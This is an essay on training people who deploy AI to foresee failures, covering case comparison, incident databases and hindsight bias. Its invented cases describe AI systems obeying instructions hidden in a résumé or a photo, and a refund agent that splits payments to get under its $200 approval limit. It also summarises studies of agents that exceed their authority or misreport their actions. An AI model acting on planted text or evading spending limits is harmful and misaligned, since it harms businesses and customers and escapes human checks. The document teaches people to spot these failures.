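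According to the researchers, comparison helps because it strips away surface detail. *Reviving inert knowledge* (Gentner, Loewenstein and colleagues, 2009) notes that a new situation mostly reminds people of old ones with similar characters and settings. Someone who reads only about the parts supplier is likely to remember a story about deliveries and not think of it when she negotiates a film deal. If she also reads about a farmer and a landlord who disagree about the harvest, she has to work out how the two stories correspond. The late parts match the poor harvest, but nothing in the farm story matches the trucks, so she can set them aside. She is left with two people who expect different things and bet on their expectations. Comparison can also help people recall similar events from their own past, which would be useful to a deployer whose company already has a similar weakness.

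These experiments, like the ones that gave firefighters and social science students stories of failure, did not measure false alarms, so a student who proposed a contingent contract every time would have scored perfectly.

### When comparison works best

Alfieri and colleagues combined 336 tests from 57 experiments on comparing cases, in subjects from algebra to negotiation. The table gives the average advantage of comparison over other ways of learning, in standard deviations.

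| Tests included | Advantage of comparing |
|---|---|
| All tests | 0.50 |
| Other group studied the same cases one after another | 0.37 |
| Learners looked for similarities only | 0.68 |
| Learners looked for similarities and differences | 0.28 |
| Teacher gave the principle before the comparison | 0.37 |
| Teacher gave the principle after the comparison | 1.18 |
| Test came immediately | 0.57 |
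| Test came on a later day | 0.22 |
| Lesson applied to the new problem unchanged | 0.52 |
| Learners had to adapt the lesson | 0.34 |

The 0.37 advantage over studying the same cases one after another is the fairest figure for deployers, because both groups saw the same material. With an advantage of that size, the average learner who compared cases would score higher than about 64% of those who studied them one at a time.

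The 1.18 is large but less reliable than it looks. It rests on 29 tests, and three of the experiments behind them come from a single 1998 paper on teaching psychology to undergraduates. All 29 tests also had learners look only for similarities. Still, it makes sense that people understand a principle better after they have struggled to find it, and holding the principle back takes no extra work for a facilitator.

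The drop to 0.22 on a later day is the most worrying number in the table. A deployer may not face a relevant decision for months, so one good session probably won't be enough. But the advantage was about the same for novices and experienced people, and in classrooms and laboratories. Simply asking learners to compare cases also worked about as well as giving them detailed questions to guide the comparison, which should help a company without a trained facilitator.

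### A comparison exercise for deployers

Suppose a facilitator writes two short cases, both invented here, about AI systems that look nothing alike.

| | Recruitment firm | Online store |
|---|---|---|
| The system's job | Sorts résumés and answers applicants | Checks photos of damaged goods and pays refunds |
| What an outsider sends | A résumé with instructions in invisible white text | A photo that includes a note saying "refund approved" |
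| What the system can do alone | Email anything in the applicant files | Pay up to $1,000 |
| What happens | It sends an applicant her rivals' salary demands | It pays for a television that still works |

Participants don't see this table at first. They read each case up to the day of launch and write down how likely the deployment is to fail and in what way. Then they read both endings and explain in writing what the two deployments had in common that let both failures happen.

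Some will answer "hidden text", which is too narrow because it doesn't fit the photo, where anyone could have read the note. Others will answer "AI can be tricked", which is true of nearly every system, so they would end up warning about all of them. If the group gets stuck, the facilitator can have them fill in the table row by row. She waits until afterward to state the principle that an outsider can write something the system reads, and that the system can then do harm without anyone checking.

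So far the participants have looked only for similarities, as the meta-analysis recommends. To avoid false alarms, they also need to learn when the principle doesn't apply, and the law professors' hypotheticals suit this well. If the recruitment assistant could open only the file of the applicant it was answering, it would have no rivals' salaries to reveal. If a recruiter had to approve every email, that would help if she read them, but doctors in MedStar's simulations missed most of the errors in AI drafts. If the firm bought a better model, the trick might work less often, but the outsider could still write to the system and the system could still send the files.

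Finally, participants get a list of ten plans, some with the same weakness and some without. They should pass a tool that summarizes the staff's own meeting notes for the staff, but not an assistant that reads suppliers' invoices and schedules payments, even though it involves neither résumés nor photos. The facilitator should repeat this step with new plans a few weeks later, since the benefit may have faded.

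A large company could test the exercise by giving half the participants the same two cases one at a time, then comparing the groups' d′ on the later list. Writing the cases is the main expense, because each cause needs at least two from different settings.

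## Experiments that taught people with AI failures

Nobody appears to have tried that comparison exercise on deployers. But researchers have used AI failures to teach people in other ways, such as having them browse an incident database, showing them related incidents while they worked, or drilling them on the kinds of question a model gets wrong. Some people listed more possible harms afterward, and some got better at predicting when a model would be wrong. But people also applied lessons to cases they didn't fit, which made some of their predictions worse.

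### Students and the AI Incident Database

Feffer, Martelaro and Heidari (2023), in *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool*, observe that AI failures repeat, and believe a major reason is that practitioners don't know about earlier ones. Some of their examples are pairs of failures at different companies, such as the chatbots from Microsoft and the South Korean startup Scatter Lab that used offensive language in 2016 and 2020. They also cite Tesla's Autopilot, which crashed into stationary emergency vehicles in 2018 and a stationary road works vehicle in 2022, but this example fits their explanation less well because Tesla presumably knew about its own crashes.

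The researchers built the first lecture of a graduate course on AI and society around the database. In 80 minutes, each student looked through ten incidents, picked one, and wrote down what went wrong, who was responsible, who suffered, and how it ended. Teams of four then searched for an incident missing from the database and submitted a report on it. Students filled in one questionnaire before the class and another within three days after it. Thirty-six students completed at least one questionnaire, and 30 completed both.

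Two-thirds of the students said the activity had made them more motivated to take the course, and the rest said it had made no difference. After the activity, more students chose safety or accountability as the most urgent value when people use AI in the real world, and fewer chose fairness, privacy or transparency.

Feffer and colleagues suspect that the students were reacting to the particular incidents in the database, which had many reports of accidents with self-driving cars and few of anyone facing serious consequences. If so, a database full of biased loan decisions might have led more of them to choose fairness instead. Earlier training in AI ethics may also have mattered. Of the ten students who had it, five chose accountability after the activity, compared with one of the other 20.

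The experiment had no control group, so the first lecture of an interesting course might have had the same effect without the database. Two of the three researchers also taught the course, and they acknowledge that students may have felt obliged to support their instructor's research. Most importantly, the students never had to predict a failure, so the experiment provides evidence only about awareness and motivation.

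### Related incidents while people work

Wang and colleagues tested Farsight, a tool closer to deployers' everyday work. It appears beside the window where someone writes a prompt for a language model. It finds news reports from the AI Incident Database that resemble the prompt, and uses a language model to suggest how people might use the planned application and what harm could follow. The full version, unlike Farsight Lite, lets users expand these suggestions into a branching diagram of uses, people affected and harms.

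The participants were 42 people at Google who built prototypes with language models. Each spent up to ten minutes listing harms that an email summarizer might cause, then used one of three aids to think about a classifier for toxic text, and then listed harms for an article summarizer without an aid. The aids were Farsight, Farsight Lite, and a written guide that combined existing advice on imagining harms, and 14 people used each.

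People who had used Farsight listed an average of 2.42 more harms on the last task than on the first, and people who had used Farsight Lite listed 3.00 more. Those who had used the written guide listed 0.14 fewer. The guide group's result suggests that an article summarizer isn't simply an easier subject than an email summarizer.

Seven people with experience in responsible AI rated all 989 harms without knowing which aid each participant had used. They rated the extra harms as no more likely or serious than the earlier ones, but they barely agreed. On a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement, their agreement was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant had suggested that a wrong summary might damage a journalist's reputation, and three raters scored the likelihood of this as 1, 3 and 4 on a four-point scale. Disagreement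 like this is a good reason for a company not to have an expert grade its staff's predictions.

Both versions of Farsight showed incidents alongside the AI's suggestions, so the experiment can't separate their effects. Feedback from participants suggests that the incidents contributed less. Participants rated the incident panel lower than the tool's other features, and some complained that the incidents weren't very relevant or that the articles took time to read. Before building the tool, the researchers asked ten prototypers to rate 15 design ideas. AI-suggested uses scored 4.1 out of 5, related incidents scored 3.3, and a feed of the latest incidents came last with 2.4.

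A report's relevance may depend partly on the reader. For the toxicity classifier, the panel often showed a report about bias in software that detects sentiment in text. Some participants quickly saw that a toxicity classifier could have the same problem, but others passed over the report, even though the two kinds of software are closely related. In a structured review, the facilitator would at least have asked them to look for a connection.

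The tools also changed where people began. Before using them, most participants started from ways the software could fail, such as producing a wrong summary. Afterward, more of them started from who would use it and for what. Many said that imagining those uses was the hardest part. Deployers should find it easier than Google's prototypers did, because they usually know who will use the system. (They may still need to know what happens a month later, and the researchers tested people only right after they had used the tool.)

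### Practice on a model's mistakes

Other researchers pick questions that a model gets right or wrong and have people practice deciding whether to use its answers, without any stories of harm.

In *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (2021), Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag hired 150 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a site for small paid tasks, to answer questions about Wikipedia passages. Workers could answer each question themselves or let an AI answer it. The AI was a simulation that was always right on some topics and always wrong on others.

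Fifty of the workers first studied nine examples. They answered each question, learned the correct answer and the AI's answer, and then saw two related questions from near the edge of the topic. Relying on the AI was the right choice for only one of them. The pair was meant to show where the lesson stopped applying, as hypotheticals do in a law class. Workers then wrote a rule for themselves, which stayed on the screen during the test.

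The right rules were very simple, like "the AI is bad at soccer", and had no exceptions. Even so, only 25 of the 50 workers found them. Fourteen wrote rules that were too broad, too narrow or focused on the wrong feature, such as "AI is good at people" when it was good at musicians. The other 11 wrote something irrelevant. In another group, which had different examples and no contrasting pairs, only 14 of 50 found the right rules.

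Workers who found the right rules scored 62.8 out of 100 on the test, and those who didn't scored 53.5. The rules may have helped, but careful workers might also have been better at both finding rules and answering questions. The taught group as a whole did about as well as 50 people who had no lessons (58.2 against 57.6). The comparison put the taught group at a disadvantage, because only the workers without lessons could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to use it.

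Lessons seemed to help people recognize which questions to answer themselves. Taught workers scored 67.6 on the questions they answered themselves, compared with 57.6 for untaught workers. They did worse than untaught workers on the questions they handed to the AI, scoring 50.7 against 57.8. Even taught workers with accurate rules often didn't follow them.

If half of the learners can't find a rule even when it has no exceptions, it makes sense to tell them the rule. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues (2023) used software to look for groups of cases where people relied on an AI too much or too little, and a language model to describe each group. In one task, participants judged whether a blurred road photo contained a traffic light, with an AI's guess on the screen. In each lesson, they judged a photo and learned whether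 they and the AI had been right. Then they read a description of the group of photos it came from, such as quiet highways at night, and advice on whether to rely on the AI for that group. At the end, they repeated the lessons they had gotten wrong.

The other task used multiple-choice exam questions, with answers from OpenAI's GPT-3.5. Each condition had about 50 people.

| Share of correct answers | Traffic lights | Exam questions |
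|---|---|---|
| AI alone | 79.0% | 72.9% |
| People alone | 78.5% | 52.8% |
| People with AI, no lessons | 77.2% | 75.0% |
| People with AI, after lessons | 82.6% | 74.4% |

The lessons helped with traffic lights but made no difference on the exam questions. Mozannar and colleagues think this is partly because GPT-3.5 was much better than the participants at the exam questions, and partly because its answers included explanations and often flagged uncertainty. People could therefore spot many of its errors without training.

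Another group practiced on traffic-light photos with feedback but no descriptions, and scored 80.4%, which wasn't significantly better than having no lessons. This doesn't establish that the descriptions helped, because 80.4% and the 82.6% scored by the group with descriptions are within each other's margin of error, and the researchers chose the two groups' practice photos by different methods. Repeating the advice on the screen during the test didn't help. People who had both the lessons and the reminders scored 79.9%.

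### Which patterns are worth teaching

A course has room for only a few lessons, so someone has to choose them. Stringham and colleagues propose two measures for judging whether a pattern in a model's errors is worth teaching:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all the model's errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct answers that fit the pattern

Both measures apply to planned uses as well as exam questions. Suppose again that a deployer plans 100 uses and 20 of them will go wrong. The patterns and numbers below are invented.

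| Pattern | Uses that fit | Failures among them | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorts résumés | 3 | 2 | 10% | 2.0 |
| Reads strangers' text and acts without approval | 15 | 10 | 50% | 2.0 |
| Uses an AI agent | 80 | 20 | 100% | 0.33 |

The résumé pattern is accurate but would catch only two failures. The pattern about agents would catch every failure but would also flag 60 uses that would have gone well. The pattern about strangers' text is the best lesson of the three, because it would catch half of the failures with only five false alarms.

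If the deployer warns about every use that fits a pattern and no others, coverage is her hit rate, and the error ratio is the number of correct warnings for each false alarm. If a miss is M times as bad as a false alarm, warning is worthwhile when the error ratio is above 1 ÷ M. Stringham and colleagues used a cutoff of 0.5, so the model had to be wrong on at least a third of the uses that fit a pattern. That would suit a deployer who thinks a miss is twice as bad as a false alarm. They point out that a lower cutoff may make sense in medicine. At M = 20, the cutoff would be 0.05, and even the pattern about agents would pass.

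Stringham and colleagues then looked for teachable patterns in 4,900 school math problems, sorted by the skill each one required. For GPT-3.5, five skills reached the cutoff and together covered 37.6% of its errors. For GPT-4o, a newer and better model, only one skill did, and it covered 11.2% of errors, so a learner who mastered that lesson would still have no warning of most of the model's errors.

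This suggests that failures become harder to teach as models improve, because the remaining errors are more scattered. But in the same data, three of Anthropic's Claude 3 models, all newer than GPT-3.5, had between four and seven such skills each. The analysis also left out one skill with an accuracy of 0%, which would have been the easiest lesson to teach. Sorting the problems another way might also reveal patterns that sorting by skill hides.

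Somebody also has to describe the patterns well. Stringham and colleagues scored automatic descriptions from 1 to 5 by how well they matched the known patterns. The method from the traffic-light experiment never averaged above 3.25, and descriptions at that level often miss something important. This could be another reason its lessons didn't help with the exam questions. Giving a language model all the errors and asking what they had in common worked better, with scores close to 4 in several tests. A deployer with good logs could do the same, but she should then check how many of her successful uses also fit each pattern.

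### Better predictions and some worse ones

Stringham and colleagues also repeated the exam-question experiment, but scored people's predictions instead of their answers. Twenty participants said for each of 20 questions whether they would use GPT-3.5, wouldn't use it, or were unsure. Then they learned descriptions of the model's strengths and weaknesses and went through the same questions again.

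Eighteen of the 20 participants predicted the model's failures more accurately after the lessons. The average improvement was 0.88 standard deviations, a large effect, with a p-value of 0.0009. People without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those with it. This experiment comes closest of those described here to measuring anticipation, because participants lost marks for false alarms as well as for misses.

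But the average hides big differences between subjects.

| Subject of the question | Correct predictions before | Correct predictions after |
|---|---|---|
| Global facts | 0.13 | 0.87 |
| Elementary mathematics | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| High school computer science | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| High school statistics | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Machine learning | 0.50 | 0.08 |
| Moral scenarios | 0.64 | 0.12 |

The lessons taught participants that the model was good at sociology but did not cover moral scenarios. Participants seem to have thought the two subjects were similar enough for the lesson to apply to both. Their predictions that the model would fail on moral scenarios fell from 16 before the lessons to three afterward. Participants also learned that the model was bad at math. They apparently extended this to machine learning, where their predictions of success fell from seven to two, although the model did better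 than they expected.

The same lessons therefore produced false reassurance on one subject and false alarms on another. False reassurance is more worrying for a deployer, who may learn that an agent handles supplier invoices well and then approve it for payroll because both involve paying people. A test after the course should include plans like this, which a lesson seems to cover but doesn't.

The experiment had no control group, so some people may have improved just by thinking about the same questions twice. The test also included questions that fit none of the taught patterns. To answer these correctly, people had to recognize that no pattern applied, which nobody could have done before learning the patterns. Scores on these questions rose from 0 to 0.63. If these scores counted toward the total, they inflated the improvement.

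The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers had first tried crowd workers, but they trusted the responses of only two of the six in a pilot. GPT-3.5 is also long out of date, and its wrong exam answers showed a lack of ability rather than misbehavior. Deployers need to predict misbehavior such as an agent deleting files nobody asked it to touch, and the subject of a question may not help much with that.

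### Whether seeing failures causes blanket distrust

In 2015, Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues introduced the idea of algorithm aversion. They found that people who had watched a statistical model make forecasts became less willing to rely on it, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. *Human aversion?* (2025) summarizes the finding as people heavily penalizing algorithms for mistakes they would forgive in a person. If reviewing failure cases has this effect, deployers may want to cancel tools that work well.

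One explanation is that people expect too much of algorithms. According to *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025), people often assume that algorithms are nearly perfect, then quickly lose trust in them after even a minor error. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency* (2025) also connects algorithm aversion with a low tolerance for algorithms' mistakes. But in some settings, people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

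Newer studies tend to measure aversion without testing what causes it. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public and people at the US military academy at West Point rejected correct advice from a computer system at almost the same rate, 45.1% and 44.4%. The study compared these two populations rather than people who had and hadn't seen the system fail, so it isn't a replication of the 2015 finding.

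The teaching experiments offer some reassurance that showing people an AI's failures doesn't necessarily make them rely on it less. After lessons on traffic lights that included AI failures, participants used the AI's answer 25.5% of the time, compared with 16.5% for people without lessons. But the lessons also covered photos where the AI was the better judge, and everyone in the experiment had read a short card giving the accuracy of the AI and of people. Stringham and colleagues also taught strengths alongside weaknesses. None of these experiments tested a course made up only of failures, which might have a different effect.

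Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026), in *Babysitting AI Agents*, studied failures that are much closer to misbehavior. They used Reddit posts to identify 23 ways agents let down the people who gave them work, such as exceeding their authority, reporting actions they never took, and continuing to run without making progress. They left out complaints that an agent wasn't good enough at a task. They wrote short scenarios based on the posts and showed five to each of 73 experienced users of AI agents.

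People who had experienced a given failure rated it 0.60 points less serious, on a five-point scale, than people who thought it plausible but hadn't experienced it. They were also 0.87 points more willing to keep giving agents work. Mittal and colleagues compare this to a finding from research on risky choices that people give more weight to a risk they have read about than to the same risk learned from experience. Deployers taking a course would read about failures, so the course could leave them warier than experiencing the same failures would.

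These results don't show that experience made anyone calmer. Someone who gave up on agents after a disaster would be unlikely to join a study of frequent users, and the participants may have experienced milder versions of the failures. The results also don't show whether the experienced users had a realistic view of the risk or had grown careless.

As a remedy, people who had only imagined a failure were more likely to suggest changing what the agent was allowed to do. Those who had experienced one tended to suggest better instructions or more manual checking, which the researchers describe as more pragmatic. The first group's suggestion may be better for a deployer, because narrower access still works when an agent ignores its instructions.

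The scenarios also helped people remember failures they had experienced. At the start of the study, participants had to describe a time when an agent had failed them, and only 36 of the 73 gave a specific example. Their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure. After participants read the scenarios, at least one person reported experiencing each kind. For example, nobody had mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who read a scenario about it said it had happened to them.

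This is also a reason to begin a session with another company's failure and then ask who has seen something similar. But the discussion shouldn't rely on memory alone, because participants expected the most serious kinds of failure, such as an agent bypassing security controls, to be among the hardest to notice. A group that has never noticed an agent doing this can't conclude that it hasn't happened.

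Besides causing distrust, learning about AI failures can discourage people. Some of the Google prototypers felt anxious or overwhelmed because Farsight showed them harms without saying what to do about them. One warned that people have an "empathy quota", so time spent worrying about these harms might displace more useful work. A case that ends with a remedy the deployer can carry out should be less discouraging, and it would also show that there are options besides accepting the AI as it is or canceling it.

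### The missing trial with working deployers

No trial published in 2026 appears to have taught working deployers with failure cases and then tested what they could predict. The closest research involves doctors, and it mostly tests the effect of giving them access to AI. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes several such randomized trials, none of which taught doctors how the AI tends to fail. In one, access to GPT-4 didn't significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning. In a more recent one, doctors diagnosed better with AI, whether it gave its opinion first or second.

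Teaching people about AI failures could be valuable. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 doctors answered 70.8% of questions correctly on their own and 82.6% with help from a language model. When the model's advice came with a source that the doctor thought supported it, doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% otherwise. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, compared with 92% otherwise.

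If accepting correct advice counts as a hit and accepting wrong advice as a false alarm, d′ was about 1.0 without a supporting source and 0.35 with one. With a source, the doctors accepted more advice but were worse at telling correct advice from wrong. They judged for themselves which sources gave support, so the advice may also have differed in other ways. A useful case for these doctors would be a wrong recommendation with a convincing citation, which would let them practice checking whether the source supports the model's claim. Teaching them to ignore citations would be a mistake, because they also accepted more correct advice when it came with a supporting source.

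Many attempts to reduce reliance on wrong AI answers intervene while people are reading the answers. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026) lists experiments with disclaimers, highlighted text and explanations, as well as one that gave people descriptions of an AI's failure patterns and measured how well they detected errors. This last experiment is closer to a course on failure cases, but its participants checked AI output rather than judging plans.

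A proper trial could be run with about 350 people in three groups, comparing a course of failures only, a course that mixes failures with successes, and no course. To have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of d standard deviations, researchers need roughly 16 ÷ d² people in each group. If a course really improved predictions by 0.88 standard deviations, 21 people per group would be enough. Planning for an effect of about 0.37, the advantage of comparing cases over studying them one after another, would be safer and would take about 117 people per group. Few companies have that many people approving uses of AI, so several would have to pool their staff.

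## Hindsight and outcome bias in case review

A course on failure cases eventually has to tell participants how each case ended, and knowing the ending biases how they see the rest of the case. Hindsight bias makes them think the ending was easier to foresee than it was. Outcome bias makes them judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

These biases often occur together, but either can occur alone. A football fan who gave her team a 50% chance before the match but later remembers saying 70% shows only hindsight bias, because she isn't judging anyone's decision. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, Baron and Hershey (1988) isolated outcome bias by telling people the odds. In one case, a man with chest pain could have a bypass operation that would relieve the pain and add five years to his life, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician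 went ahead with the operation. Twenty students rated the decision from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). The average rating was 0.85 when the man lived and −0.05 when he died, although his death was no reason to revise the 8% risk.

Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated this with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending. People rated the physician's decision 1.81 after a success and 0.45 after a death. Only 44 said that outcomes shouldn't count when judging a decision, and even they rated successful decisions higher. A facilitator who assumes that everyone in a case review judges decisions separately from their outcomes will be wrong about most of them.

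### Fischhoff's experiments

Research on hindsight bias grew partly out of a complaint about case reviews. In *Hindsight bias*, an introduction to some of his papers, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff recalls that his dissertation was inspired by Paul Meehl's essay "Why I do not attend case conferences."

In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, published in 1975 and reprinted in 2003, students read short accounts of unfamiliar events, including an 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence saying how the war ended, but the ending varied by group, so most of them learned a false one. Everyone then estimated how likely each ending had been, given the facts in the account.

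| Ending | Estimate by students told no ending | Estimate by students told this ending |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 34% | 57% |
| Gurkha victory | 21% | 38% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32% | 48% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12% | 27% |

Across all the events studied, every ending seemed more likely to the students who believed it had happened, by an average of 10.8 percentage points. The odds rose most for the endings that had seemed least likely, which is a problem for anyone teaching with rare failures.

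Knowing the ending also changed which facts seemed important. The account mentioned that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses". Students who thought the British had won rated this fact's relevance at 5.78 out of 7, compared with 4.28 for students who didn't know the ending.

Fischhoff then tested whether people could ignore the ending. He told 80 other students an ending and asked them to answer as they would have without knowing it. Their estimates were still 9.2 points too high. In a third experiment, students guessed the answers of people who hadn't known the ending, and knowing it raised their guesses by 8.7 points. Those students would presumably judge a manager who launched an AI agent just as unfairly, by overestimating how well the manager could have predicted what it would do.

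Fischhoff's preferred explanation is that as soon as people hear an outcome, they absorb it into everything else they know without noticing, and so keep no separate memory of their earlier view. He also suggests that they may reason backward from the ending, much as someone who solves a maze from the exit never sees the wrong turns. If so, a warning can't do much, because people learn from it only that their estimate is probably too high, not by how much or which facts they would have overlooked. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff's look back at the field, concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, so a slide about hindsight bias at the start of a session probably won't help.

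Attempts to repeat Fischhoff's 1975 study have had mixed results. FORRT's record of them, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, with 890 participants and an effect of 0.60 standard deviations, and two failures. One of the failures, Seda and colleagues' *Hindsight Bias* (2025), repeated the second experiment with 431 Brazilians and found an overall effect of only 0.12. People may also be better at setting an ending aside than Fischhoff thought. In an experiment described in *Pragmatic, constructive, and reconstructive memory influences on the hindsight bias*, people who knew the ending gave it a 59% chance on average, then lowered this to 49% when they had to answer as if they didn't know it. Answering both questions may have helped them see the difference.

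There is little doubt that hindsight bias exists, but its size in any particular group is much less certain. Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, count more than 800 papers that feature it, in settings from labor disputes to terrorist attacks.

### Doctors judging other doctors

Doctors who review cases are in a fairly similar position to participants in a structured review, and they show both hindsight and outcome bias. Plaum, Visser and colleagues (2024), in *Using case vignettes to study the presence of outcome, hindsight, and implicit bias*, sent four emergency cases to 191 Dutch physicians, most of whom had at least ten years of experience. Each case described the patient and the care, then gave a good outcome, a bad outcome or none. The physicians judged whether the care was adequate and how likely a bad outcome had been, and the outcome they were given affected their answers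 in three of the cases.

| | Abdominal pain | Trauma | Chest pain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Care adequate, no ending given | 84% | 31% | 8% |
| Care adequate, good ending | 88% | 43% | 24% |
| Care adequate, bad ending | 44% | 9% | 5% |
| Estimated chance of a bad outcome, no ending given | 14.9% | 32.1% | 49.2% |
| Estimated chance of a bad outcome, bad ending | 32.4% | 43.5% | 62.2% |

The estimates show hindsight bias. The ratings of care probably reflect both hindsight and outcome bias, since a doctor who thinks the danger was obvious will be harder on whoever missed it. Outcome bias can also make reviewers more lenient, as in the chest pain case. The researchers had chosen it as an example of poor care, but three times as many doctors called the care adequate when told that the patient did well as when not told the outcome.

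The fourth case, a headache, showed no effect. Doctors put the chance of a bad outcome between 6.6% and 8% whichever ending they read, and their ratings of the care hardly differed. Plaum and colleagues suggest that all the doctors recognized the bad outcome as rare. The care was also the best of the four, so even someone looking for a mistake would have found little to criticize. One case can't show which of these two factors mattered more. Deployers will rarely have either advantage, because few know how often a given kind of agent fails and there is no agreed standard for setting one up.

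Outcomes also affect trainees' grades. Van Sassen, Mamede and colleagues (2025), in *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation of Resident Clinical Reasoning?*, had 62 supervisors grade the decisions of fictional trainee doctors. In one case, a trainee treats a breathless patient for pneumonia without considering a blood clot in the lung. The patient either recovers or turns out to have the clot. Identical decisions scored an average of 6.26 out of 10 after good outcomes, above the Dutch pass mark of 6, and 5.25 after bad ones, below it.

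Almost all of the supervisors' written comments (97%) were about the trainee's reasoning, not the outcome, so a trainee who reads them can't tell that the outcome had any influence. Supervisors also graded each case again after writing their comments, and the scores didn't change, so stopping to reflect doesn't seem to be enough to remove that influence.

Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, found a similar bias in the kind of judgment used to identify the causes of accidents. They took 21 cases in which anesthesia had gone wrong and wrote a second version of each, changing only whether the injury was temporary or permanent. The 112 anesthesiologists who reviewed the cases were more likely to call the care inappropriate when the injury was permanent. The cases came from a study of malpractice claims which, according to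 APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies*, relied on independent reviewers to identify substandard care. People who label the causes in an AI incident database have the same problem, and they will probably judge the worst incidents most harshly.

### What participants learn from an obvious ending

Participants who think the danger was obvious tend to stop looking for causes once they have found one. Roese and Vohs point out that the first cause to come to mind is often something a person did. Investigators traced the Concorde crash of 2000 to a piece of metal on the runway, which an observer might have missed by blaming the pilot and looking no further. A group reviewing an AI failure could just as easily blame the manager who approved the system and stop looking.

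In *Complexity in simulation-based education* (2016), Motavalli and Nestel describe how people can draw a simple lesson from a complicated case. A medical student and a nursing student are treating a simulated patient whose blood pressure drops slightly, recovers and then collapses. The medical student sends the nursing student for help only after the patient's heart stops. Afterward, everyone agrees that the medical student should have called for help much earlier. But that would have left him alone with the patient while the patient might still have recovered. The students may have learned to call for help early in simulations, which usually end in disaster, without learning how to tell when a real patient needs it.

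The equivalent in a course for deployers would be "always require human approval". That rule is correct for every case in which an agent did damage, but teaching it would make participants more cautious without improving their judgment.

Hindsight can also make people overconfident. In a study that Roese and Vohs describe, people watched a video about a couple and guessed which partner had been unfaithful. Those who learned they had guessed right later rated themselves as better at understanding people in general. In a course that covers only failures, someone who habitually predicts failure would be right every time, which could encourage the same overconfidence.

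Studying other companies' failures is easier on deployers' self-esteem but may make hindsight bias worse, because the deployers are bystanders. Roese and Vohs suggest that bystanders tend to say they knew a bad result would happen, while people who had some control over it tend to say that nobody could have seen it coming.

A more coherent story strengthens hindsight bias, so cutting every detail that led nowhere makes a case more readable but more misleading. Meguerdichian, Trottier and colleagues (2024), in *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*, warn that facilitators who run the same scenario repeatedly find it hard to remember how it looked the first time, and may judge learners too harshly.

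### What an outcome can fairly teach

An obvious reply is that people should change their minds when they learn how something turned out, since otherwise there would be no point in studying cases.

Fischhoff accepts this. He imagines someone who has seen four wars just like the one in Nepal, of which the Gurkhas won two. If they win a fifth, she can reasonably raise her estimate for the next such war from 50% (two out of four) to 60% (three out of five). But she can't reasonably claim that she would have said 60% before the fifth war, or criticize a general who said 50%. Roese and Vohs likewise say that knowledge gained from an outcome is useful for current and future decisions, but that using it to judge what someone should have known earlier is an error.

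How much people can learn from an outcome also depends on what they already know. In Baron and Hershey's comparison, someone who draws a red card learns something about a deck of unknown composition but nothing about an ordinary deck, provided each card goes back before the next draw. Deployers of a new kind of AI agent are closer to the first case, so a single failure should change their estimates somewhat.

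Outcomes can be fair evidence about a decision if reviewers don't know what the decision-maker knew. Someone who hears only that an agent wiped a company's records may reasonably suspect carelessness, because careless launches presumably go wrong more often. The outcome adds much less evidence once the case describes the tests, the warnings and the alternatives. A three-line database entry gives reviewers little to judge by except the result, but a good case writer can supply enough detail that they don't have to rely on it.

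In a session, it would help to ask two separate questions: "Was this a reasonable decision, given what the manager knew?" and "What will we do differently now?" The decision may have been reasonable even if the group finds many things to change.

### A refund agent, told in two ways

Here is a short invented case, written first in the way an incident report might tell it.

An AI agent at an online furniture store paid $48,000 in refunds that staff would have refused. The agent could pay up to $200 by itself and had to pass larger claims to staff, but it got around the limit by splitting large refunds into smaller payments. It had already split a refund during its trial, but the operations manager launched it anyway.

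The second version stops at the decision.

> An online furniture store has an 11-day backlog of refund requests, and its operations manager is considering an AI agent. The agent would pay refunds of up to $200 by itself and pass larger ones to staff. Its instructions are to follow the refund policy and settle requests as quickly as possible. In a trial on 400 old requests, the agent agreed with staff on 388. In the other 12, it refused refunds to seven customers who were owed money, misread the currency four times, and proposed paying one $260 refund as two payments of $130. That customer had returned two chairs. The supplier says the software applies the limit to each payment. Two employees worry that the agent will be too strict. The manager can launch on Monday, launch with a lower limit, or extend the trial by a month.

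In the first version, the split refund looks like a warning that the manager ignored, because it is the only thing readers learn about the trial. In the second, it is one of 12 disagreements, the two chairs seem to explain it, and the staff are worried about the opposite problem. A careful participant could still foresee the failure, probably from the supplier's remark, since a limit on each payment doesn't limit the total. That lesson would help with any agent that can spend money. Readers of the first version are more likely to learn the familiar lesson that managers shouldn't ignore warning signs.

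Stopping a case at the decision prevents hindsight and outcome bias while participants don't know the ending. Business cases do this, but M&M conferences rarely can. Motavalli and Nestel suggest pausing a simulation before anything serious happens, or sometimes ending it there. But participants in a course on failures will guess that a case ends badly, so withholding the ending works only if some cases end well.

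### Forecasts, other endings and good luck

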